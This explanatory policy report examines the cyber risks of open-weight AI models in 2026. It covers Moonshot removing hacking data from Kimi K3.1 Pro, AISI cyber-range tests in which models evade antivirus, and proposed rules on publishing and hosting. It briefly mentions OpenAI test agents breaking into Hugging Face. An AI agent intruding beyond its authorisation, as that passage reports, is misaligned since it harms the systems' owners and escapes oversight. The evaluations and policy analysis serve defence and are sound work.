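The best-documented AI attacks of the period involved closed models. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had earlier published reports of criminals and spies using Claude. Anthropic can monitor and report the misuse of Claude, but Z.ai cannot do the same for copies of GLM-5.3 on private computers, so these cases do not mean that attackers prefer closed models.

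### Lambert's claim and his doubts

In April, people had expected much worse from a model like Mythos Preview in the wrong hands. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on April 10 that "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicted chaos because attackers would have exploits for almost all software. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe".

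Six months later, Lambert argued that these warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had become as capable as the models they concerned, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, he wrote, security incidents would have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected existing risks to grow faster, without a sudden jump in danger. He welcomed the chance to test the warnings, because people who feared open-weight models had in effect predicted that current ones would cause substantial harm of a new kind.

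After the October disclosures, Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He wrote that the chaos Mowshowitz had expected had so far affected mainly companies running large digital services, but that this could change.

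Lambert used Epoch AI's Firefox result to explain why an exploit does not immediately cause harm. An attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page. Someone who wants money must then find something valuable in the stolen files and use it without being caught. A model that makes one step easier may leave the others as obstacles, at least until attackers automate those too.

His claim about April is difficult to test because Z.ai did not publish GLM-5.3 in April. By the time it did, Project Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months finding and fixing flaws. If criminals had received Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, users would not yet have had Mozilla's fixes, for example. A calm September could therefore mean that the danger was always exaggerated or that the head start reduced it.

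The slow pace of open-source repairs favours Lambert's explanation. If patching were the only thing preventing disaster, thousands of unpatched flaws should have given attackers plenty of ways to cause one. But these flaws are not public, and many are less serious than Claude's ratings indicate. Attackers would have to find the useful ones themselves and then profit from them.

In another, more specific forecast from April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected more attacks through known flaws that users had not yet patched, which would increase the risk of large disruptions and data breaches. Epoch AI demonstrated that an open-weight model can support such attacks, and attackers exploited the PHP flaws on decoy servers soon after disclosure. But the best-known disruption in October came from website operators restricting access as a precaution.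 It is still unknown whether attacks through unpatched flaws became more common overall.

### Saxe's case for wide access

On July 1, before GLM-5.3 was published, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made the broader argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that the effect of a new hacking ability depends on who adopts it and how quickly. Defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software and networks under attack, so they can check both with AI before an attacker does.

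Saxe also thinks that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation, as companies discover when they pay for a penetration test. AI adds little to what such a team can achieve, but it could greatly help a company that has been failing to keep attackers out. He notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming crime.

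He believes that determined attackers will avoid closed models because the companies running them can monitor and ban users, so restricting access mostly deprives defenders. He would offer the best closed models widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

Saxe accepts that more open-weight releases from American companies would give attackers abilities that nobody can monitor. He favours such releases anyway because he considers dependence on Chinese models a greater danger. He argues that if most companies in democratic countries ran Chinese models on their servers, they would depend on software that the Chinese government might influence. He also thinks that stopping the spread of these abilities would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have on other issues.

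Saxe also takes the danger of open-weight models seriously in another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He describes attackers running a model on private computers, where no provider can see the work, and supervising teams of AI agents that break into networks and move through them. The two essays are compatible because, if the main danger comes from models that attackers run privately, tighter restrictions on Mythos would do little to reduce it, and defenders would need better tools.

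Saxe expects defenders to act quickly because they are losing, which is the weakest part of his case. Open-source maintainers had help finding flaws but lacked the time to check all the reports and write fixes. His point about skilled attackers also leaves out less skilled ones. If a state's hackers can already break into a hospital, GLM-5.3 changes little for them, but it may matter a great deal to a small criminal group that couldn't do so before.

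### How much the quiet shows

Harm from GLM-5.3 may appear late. Criminal groups need time to obtain hardware, test a new tool and fit it into their methods. Spies who enter a network may stay hidden for months to keep collecting information. No case is publicly known after two months, but that is a short time for judging either group.

Victims may also notice an attack without learning which model the attacker used. Hugging Face could see that AI agents had broken into its systems, but it took a disclosure from OpenAI to establish whose they were. Z.ai would have no comparable records of an agent someone built from the published weights. Some victims keep attacks secret to protect their reputations.

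A simple calculation shows how much this could hide. Suppose that each successful attack with an open-weight model has a probability q of becoming public and being traced to the model. If n such attacks take place independently, the chance that none comes to light is:

P(no known case) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, there is about a 36% chance that 20 successful attacks would produce no known case. With 100 attacks, that chance falls below 1%. Nobody knows the true value of q, but it is probably lower for espionage than for extortion, because extortionists have to contact their victims.

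If attackers had shut down power grids or hospitals in many countries, people would have noticed, even without knowing which model was responsible. The absence of such events by early November is therefore good evidence against the prediction of an immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence against an increase in ordinary theft and spying, which can go unnoticed. Brockman and Lambert both expected this kind of acceleration.

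## Hacking data is removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro, October to December 2026

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks, then delayed releasing its weights for two weeks. Two months later, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, instead removed hacking material from the later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. The model was still far better at exploiting software flaws than its predecessor, Kimi K3. In December, AISI found it about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks.

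### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The company relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

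As this training increased, the model steadily improved at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although somebody must have chosen to include the security tasks.

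Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did not aim to remove all of the model's hacking ability. It argued that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually.

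The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But a limit based on closed models rises whenever a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, which allows open-weight models to improve too. The comparison also covers only ability, and a slightly weaker model may still add to the risk if nobody can monitor it.

### A loss of 9.5 points

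Moonshot measured the effect of the removal with its own test of exploit development. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

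| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cost 9.5 points, but the released model still scored 47.7 points above Kimi K3. Without the removal, the improvement would have been 57.2 points, so the removal prevented about a sixth of it:

9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.17

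This may understate the effect, because a model that already solves most tasks has little room to improve. The odds of success, which account for this, were about 9.5 to 1 for the unfiltered version, 4.3 to 1 for the released version and 1 to 2 for Kimi K3. On the logarithmic scale that CAISI uses to compare models, removing the hacking data prevented a little over a quarter of the improvement, and most of the improvement remained by either measure.

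The test may also have been very small. All four percentages are possible with as few as 21 tasks, with scores of 7, 17, 18 and 19. If Moonshot used 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck. Luck would be a much less likely explanation for the improvement of ten tasks over Kimi K3. The percentages also fit a test with two or three times as many tasks, which would make the effect of the removal more certain.

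Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot check the scores or judge how hard the tasks are, but the tasks were probably easier than those in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that K3 failed to run an attacker's code in any of ExploitBench's 41 browser tasks. A score of 81% on Moonshot's test therefore doesn't mean that a model could exploit 81% of the flaws an attacker might find.

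Whether K3.1 Pro made the best open-weight models better at hacking also depends on the test. On Moonshot's test, removing the hacking data moved K3.1 Pro from just ahead of DeepSeek's open model to just behind it. On an independent index by Artificial Analysis, the released K3.1 Pro scored higher, at 64%, than a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 57%.

Moonshot does not say whether further training would restore what it removed. Judging by its own figures, an attacker would probably gain little by trying, since even a complete reversal would only give them the unfiltered version, which scored 9.5 points higher. An attacker with enough hardware to train a model of about 3 trillion weights might do better to train it deliberately on hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

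### Why programming skill carries over to hacking

To fix a bug, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with its input, and find where it stops doing what its author intended. The programmer then forms a theory about the cause, tests it by running the program, reads the result and tries again. An attacker goes through the same steps, and differs mostly in wanting to control the unintended behaviour rather than stop it.

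Writing exploits also requires some specialised knowledge, such as how operating systems try to block attacks. But much of this knowledge appears in ordinary technical documentation, and a model needs it to write operating-system code. A filter strict enough to catch all of it would also remove material that programmers use every day.

Writing exploits takes persistence as much as knowledge. Exploits rarely work at the first attempt, so a model has to learn from each failure without losing track of its plan. Moonshot described a harmless example of this skill, in which it had K3.1 Pro build a simulation of a walking human body. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. When the obvious adjustments failed to improve the arm movements, the model ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. It also found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles.

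Scores from Artificial Analysis fit this explanation. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compares the two Kimi models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Programming jobs on a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 13% | 67% |
| Hacking tasks (CyberGym-E2E-AA) | 58% | 95% |
| Combined hacking tests (Cyber Index) | 41% | 64% |
| Tasks in business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 58% | 73% |
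| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 59% | 61% |
| Physics problems (CritPt) | 23% | 25% |

The model improved most at work that involves many steps, using tools and correcting mistakes. It improved very little in physics or scientific programming. Hacking was among the skills that improved most, even though Moonshot had removed the hacking data. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, the released model scored two points more than Daybreak Blue, the service OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, but with scores this close to 100%, the difference is weak evidence of which is better.

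Carry-over from programming is one possible explanation, but there are others. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which had already finished pre-training and could solve a third of the exploit tasks. The extra training may have taught the model to make better use of security knowledge it already had. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some relevant text. Moonshot's comparison shows the effect of removing security data late in training, but it can't separate these causes. To do that, researchers would need a model that was equally good at programming but had been trained without any security material.

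An exploit test also doesn't measure how much the removal hurt defenders. A small loss in exploit development could accompany a larger or smaller loss in the skills that Hugging Face's responders needed in July, such as interpreting an attack log.

### AISI's test of the released model

On December 8 AISI published a comparison of K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which had come out in June. AISI tested both models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Both had the same agent software, a standard set of hacking tools and no internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and tested K3.1 Pro as released.

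The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every computer runs antivirus software, and the network doesn't accept weaker ways of logging in. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network, with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. The computers have up-to-date software, and user accounts are more restricted. The third range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route, and security reviewers had found no way to break in.

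Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports these results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts completed; step 20 on average | 2 of 10 completed; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | None of 10 completed; step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

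There were too few attempts to conclude from these differences that Kimi was better, and AISI could not rule out modest differences in either direction. AISI concluded that both models could attack networks like Doing Life by themselves and get around the antivirus software. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model it has found that can do this.

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, so AISI did not need to modify or trick it. Moonshot's removal of hacking data was therefore the main remaining obstacle to misuse in these tests, but the model still performed at least as well as Mythos 5. AISI tested only the released version, so the results don't show how much better the unfiltered one would have done.

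The test also measured different skills from Moonshot's test. These ranges mainly require a model to connect known weaknesses into a long attack, and AISI did not test exploit development on them, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the 9.5-point loss. They suggest that a developer could somewhat reduce one hacking skill and still publish a model that is dangerous because of another.

Each successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, three successes in ten attempts on Doing Life would cost $140 each, and the single success on the advanced version would cost $420. These figures are for using the model through a programming interface, not for running it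 privately.

The ranges lacked defences that real networks have. As on AISI's earlier ranges, no person or program responded to the attacks, whereas a real company's staff might disconnect a computer or change passwords after a failed attempt. Both Doing Life ranges also contained a route that AISI had planted, so a persistent attacker could be sure that one existed. None of the ranges included the cloud services that many companies use.

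Some real networks are easier targets in other ways. A company that runs outdated software or has no antivirus protection is less secure than Doing Life. AISI's result is more worrying for such a company than for a bank with a security team on duty all night.

Zero Energy shows that good security could still stop both models, but this may not last. The week before, AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the same network. AISI cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027. K3.1 Pro was released about four and a half months after Mythos 5, in line with AISI's earlier estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models.

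### Whether biology is easier to isolate

Removing data has looked more effective in biology, where the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than chance on difficult questions about sensitive topics. But *Deep Ignorance* filtered all the training data from the start, while Moonshot filtered only the later stages. Some of the difference may therefore come from when the data was filtered rather than from the subject.

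There are still good reasons to expect a difference between hacking and virology. A model looking for a flaw in a program can read the code that contains it, and a skilled programmer can work out the rest. It is harder to tell from a virus's genome how the virus will behave in a person. Scientists have to find that out by experiment, and a model that has never read their results cannot easily deduce them from general biology.

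Software also gives quick feedback. A model can run an exploit, see within seconds that it failed and try something else, so it can rediscover some of what a filter removed. A comparable test in biology needs a laboratory, materials and skilled staff, and may take days or weeks. General reasoning can make each experiment more useful but cannot do much to shorten the time cells take to grow.

Commercial pressures also differ. Many customers want a model that programs better, and the training that improves programming also seems to improve hacking. A developer that filters out detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses disappoints far fewer people, provided that the filter keeps ordinary medical knowledge.

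These advantages shrink if a model can find the missing facts elsewhere. That requires skills such as searching for and comparing scientific papers, and K3.1 Pro's progress in long tasks suggests that these skills can improve quickly. Protein models are also an exception, because their missing data is often public and retraining them has been cheap.

Maier suggests asking other developers to publish scores for both filtered and unfiltered versions of their models, as Moonshot did. In biology, the comparison would be most informative if developers repeated it for each new model and let the models use documents and search tools. If the filtered versions improved almost as fast as the unfiltered ones, general scientific skill would be making up for the missing knowledge, much as programming skill appears to have done in K3.1 Pro.

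## Rules on publishing, hosting and using open models, 2024 to 2026

Z.ai decided to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, and Moonshot decided how much hacking data to remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Governments could make such decisions instead, or place duties on the sites that host models and the companies that rent out computers. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers and officials in California, Washington, Brussels and Beijing considered most of these options.

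### No special rule

The simplest policy is to let developers publish what they like and to prosecute people who misuse it under ordinary laws against hacking. It places no requirements on developers and would have changed nothing for GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro. Defenders get each new model immediately and without asking permission, but so do attackers, and nobody has to warn software makers beforehand.

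Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports this policy. He argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, published in The Batch, that the developers of closed models are lobbying to hamper their open-weight competitors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed how open models make defence easier. His argument about defence, like David Sacks's similar one, is stronger for analysing attacks than for building exploits.

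The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open-weight models. But in August 2026, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

### Testing before release and California's SB 1047

A testing rule requires developers to find out what a model can do before they publish it. The best-known attempt was SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test each model and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

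SB 1047 would have made publishing open weights riskier without banning it. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for altered copies unless someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning them. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so developers would have had to account for it in their tests. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled.

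The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. GLM-5.3 gives some support to his objection, because Z.ai produced the model's hacking ability by fine-tuning an existing model, and the cost of the original training is a poor guide to what later training will add.

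A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it gives the state no power to block a release. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal testing of the largest models before release.

The main government tests of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro came too late to influence publication. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights were due, and AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro five weeks after Moonshot released the model. A rule requiring testing before release would have given officials such results in time, but would not by itself have given them the power to block publication.

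Testing places little burden on defenders, who may have to wait a few weeks for a new model. Testing therefore has support among people who disagree about much else, including the AI Frontiers commentator who opposes most limits on open models.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law that applies to open-weight models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, for regulators and for companies that use the models in products. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. Llama 2's licence does not qualify because it restricts use by large companies. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

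The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and notify the European Commission, whether or not they publish the weights.

A model's total size does not determine which side of this limit it falls on. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

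operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Suppose a model with 750 billion weights uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

That is below the limit, though further training could push the model over it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users.

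A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users because developers can hardly monitor a model after publishing its weights. The French company Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, reportedly committed to the code.

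The duties for new models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai and Moonshot both published their weights after that date. If their models exceeded the limit, the companies had to test them and reduce the risks, but the Act did not forbid publication. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. For open weights, such an order could remove a download page but not the copies people already have.

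The EU AI Act mostly does not apply to people who modify a model. The European Commission's guidelines treat them as developers only if they use more than about a third of the computing that went into training the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Delayed and tiered release

A timing rule would let developers publish a model after defenders had used it for a while. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, propose a version in which the degree of openness depends on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. They want government institutes to set the risk thresholds and test methods. The developer would then present a safety case, which is a precise claim that the model is safe enough, with evidence and an argument linking that evidence to the claim.

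They were responding to inconsistent decisions by companies. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and DeepSeek published an update of R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general tests. The example shows that one company's caution does not bind another, although general scores do not measure help with weapons, as the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges.

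Suppose, as before, that a fix takes two weeks to write and 45 days to install. If maintainers had received GLM-5.3's findings on August 14, when Z.ai announced the model, users would have been reasonably safe by October 12. A two-week delay leaves no time to install the fix after it is written.

Delaying a release helps defenders in the early tiers but makes other defenders wait. A volunteer maintainer who could not get Mythos 5 would have gone without GLM-5.3 for another six weeks. The delay also helps less if another developer publishes a comparable model in the meantime. On Moonshot's exploit test, for instance, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did slightly better than the released K3.1 Pro.

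### A ban above a capability threshold

Lawmakers could ban developers from publishing any model above a set level of ability. Seger and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2023, licensing for the most capable models.

The effect would depend heavily on where lawmakers set the limit. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so a limit of 50% would have blocked it, but a limit of 57%, the score CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, would not have. Differences in how testers set up a model can easily change its score by that much, so developers and regulators would argue about the test method as well as the limit.

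A limit on one skill can also miss a danger that comes from another. Moonshot had lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at building exploits, but AISI found the model about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks. Regulators would also have to test a deliberately retrained version of a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because retraining could take a model above the limit after its release.

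A ban harms defenders more than a test or a delay because it has no end date, but it could still leave them some useful models. GLM-5.2 scored about 24% on ExploitBench, so a ban with a 50% threshold would have left Hugging Face's responders the model they used in July. Small organisations would have lost GLM-5.3, which is better at finding flaws, and they are the least likely to have a closed model of similar ability.

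### US export law and Chinese models

US export rules mostly exempt published material. The Commerce Department does not control ordinary software or technology that anyone can obtain without restrictions, which includes weights on a public website. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule explicitly excluded published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

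The government can also restrict exports by writing privately to a single company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the June 12, 2026 order to Anthropic most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly for chips bound for China, but never as broadly as against Anthropic. Cremean (2026) writes in *AI Export Controls* that the openness of much AI software complicates applying the act.

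A similar letter might delay an American developer that had not yet published its weights, though the company could challenge it in court as a restriction on speech. A letter sent after publication would achieve little. In May 2013, the State Department used stricter rules on weapons exports to make a Texas group take down its plans for a 3D-printed gun, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days.

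Export law gives the US government even less control over weights that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China. American politicians have therefore proposed restricting their import and use. A bill that Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban the import of AI technology from China. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would generally stop federal agencies from using models from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

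Supporters of these bills worry mainly about spying, censorship and dependence on China, and a ban on official use may make sense on those grounds. The ban would do nothing to stop misuse, because attackers would not obey it. Defenders who obey it would lose access to the best open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, unless lawmakers made an exception for security work. American replacements are weaker. Amazon's Ergo trailed the best closed models by about six months in general ability, roughly twice as far as K3.1 Pro did.

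### China's proposal of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their catalogue of controlled exports. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the catalogue contains one list of technologies that nobody may export from China and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted.

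The draft places AI that generates and mutates malicious code on the banned list and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws on the restricted list. The commerce ministry fears that non-state groups could use the malware technology against critical infrastructure, military and government systems, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

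Whether the controls would reach published weights depends on when the developer published them and which list applies:

- **Weights already public.** The ministry plans to exempt technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. GLM-5.3 would be exempt.
- **New weights on the restricted list.** A developer that wants to publish them gets an automatic licence, almost as soon as it files the application.
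- **New weights on the banned list.** The developer could not publish them at all.

The ministry's explanation does not make clear whether a general-purpose model that can write malicious code would count as banned technology. If so, the ban would cover most capable models, which hardly fits the promise of quick approval for open-source releases. The ministry probably means specialised malware tools. A model trained to find flaws, such as GLM-5.3, looks more like restricted technology and would get its licence automatically.

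The controls can also cover general-purpose models because of their scale. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that listed the criteria as more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or abilities that rank in the world's top ten. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on data that the state classes as "core", even if their abilities are harmless.

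One part took effect at once and requires exporters, from October 16 until the final rules, to register listed technologies with the commerce ministry before sending them abroad, as CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) sets out. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission to publish models and operate overseas, according to the post that Stan describes. The registration duty did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro on November 4.

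Companies may serve foreign customers through an app or programming interface without an export licence. This makes sense if the aim is to control misuse, because the developer can still monitor those customers. But the ministry also promises near-instant approval for open publication, the form of export it will be least able to control afterwards. Foreign defenders would therefore lose little. The main exception is a defender who wants a private copy of a restricted, unpublished model.

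Commercial interests help explain the leniency. Chinese developers have won users abroad partly by offering weights for download, and they reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and adoption, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Officials had discussed stricter rules, and in July Reuters reported talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public comment period for the October draft closed on November 15.

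The same draft adds technologies involving disease-causing microbes. In a public health emergency, exporters of restricted technology would get an automatic licence so that the controls do not delay help to foreign laboratories.

### Developer liability

Under a liability rule, victims can sue a developer after a model causes harm, but the state does not decide in advance what the developer may publish. The prospect of paying damages is meant to make developers careful. Seger and colleagues listed liability among the measures they favoured.

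China's highest court has chosen a fault-based standard of liability for AI software, as Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A victim must prove both harm and the provider's fault, although according to official commentary, developers must take more care with more autonomous systems. The EU's new product liability law, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but lawyers can dispute whether a company that gives away weights to win customers qualifies.

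Had GLM-5.3 helped someone break into a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would first have to prove that the attacker used it. If victims can trace only one attack in 20 to the model behind it, a developer can expect to pay for at most 5% of the damage:

expected payment ≤ 0.05 × total damage

That is a weak incentive, and it is even weaker for a company with few assets where the victim sues. The threat of a lawsuit is more serious for a large American developer, which may respond by publishing weaker models or none. That would leave defenders with models from companies that are harder to sue.

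### Duties on hosting sites

Most people download open-weight models from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. A rule for hosts would apply to those sites even when regulators could not enforce rules against the developer.

Hugging Face's own policy already forbids content designed to damage computers or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. This wording comes from a copy of the policy on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts. It also moderates some models case by case when they fit none of the forbidden categories. According to its *Moderation* page, the site opens a public discussion when a user reports a model.

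Hugging Face's policy has not kept out models whose safeguards have been removed. The site listed more than 6,000 of them in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In November the AI policy publication Transformer counted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. These tags make the models easy to find, so Hugging Face evidently does not treat the removal of refusals as a violation in itself. The number of these models is a poor measure of danger, since it includes small and outdated ones, and many people want a model that does not refuse harmless questions.

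Security workers are among them. If hosts had to delete every such copy, skilled attackers could make their own, while many small defenders could not.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, restricts a project under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy when attackers are using the project to deliver malicious software. It often does this by requiring a login, and it lifts the restriction later where it can. It does not try to remove dual-use material permanently. Restricting access stops an attack that depends on files on GitHub, but a downloaded model keeps working without its host.

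Deleted models also tend to reappear. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organised an archiving effort and moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face. This suggests that pressure on a host works best when every large host faces it.

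A hosting rule might have reduced the roughly 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face counted in a month, but Z.ai could still have offered the file on its own website. Governments have so far aimed their rules at other material. Australia's online safety standards, for example, cover sites that distribute AI models, but they concern child sexual abuse and terrorism. Hugging Face scans files for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face* page, but these scans do not measure what a model can do.

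### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Cloud companies could check who is renting their chips and what for. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to do this whenever a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with hacking.

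These proposals were about training, which is far more conspicuous than misuse. A data-centre chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the bill comes to about $140 million, and a cloud company would notice such a customer. Each of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 in computing, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. To catch an attacker who spends that little, the company would have to check nearly everyone who rents a few chips.

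Having to prove their identity would not burden most defenders much, though it might exclude some volunteers and people in countries under sanctions. Having their work inspected would burden them more. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines partly to keep stolen passwords inside the company, and a smaller victim that has to rent machines would want the same privacy.

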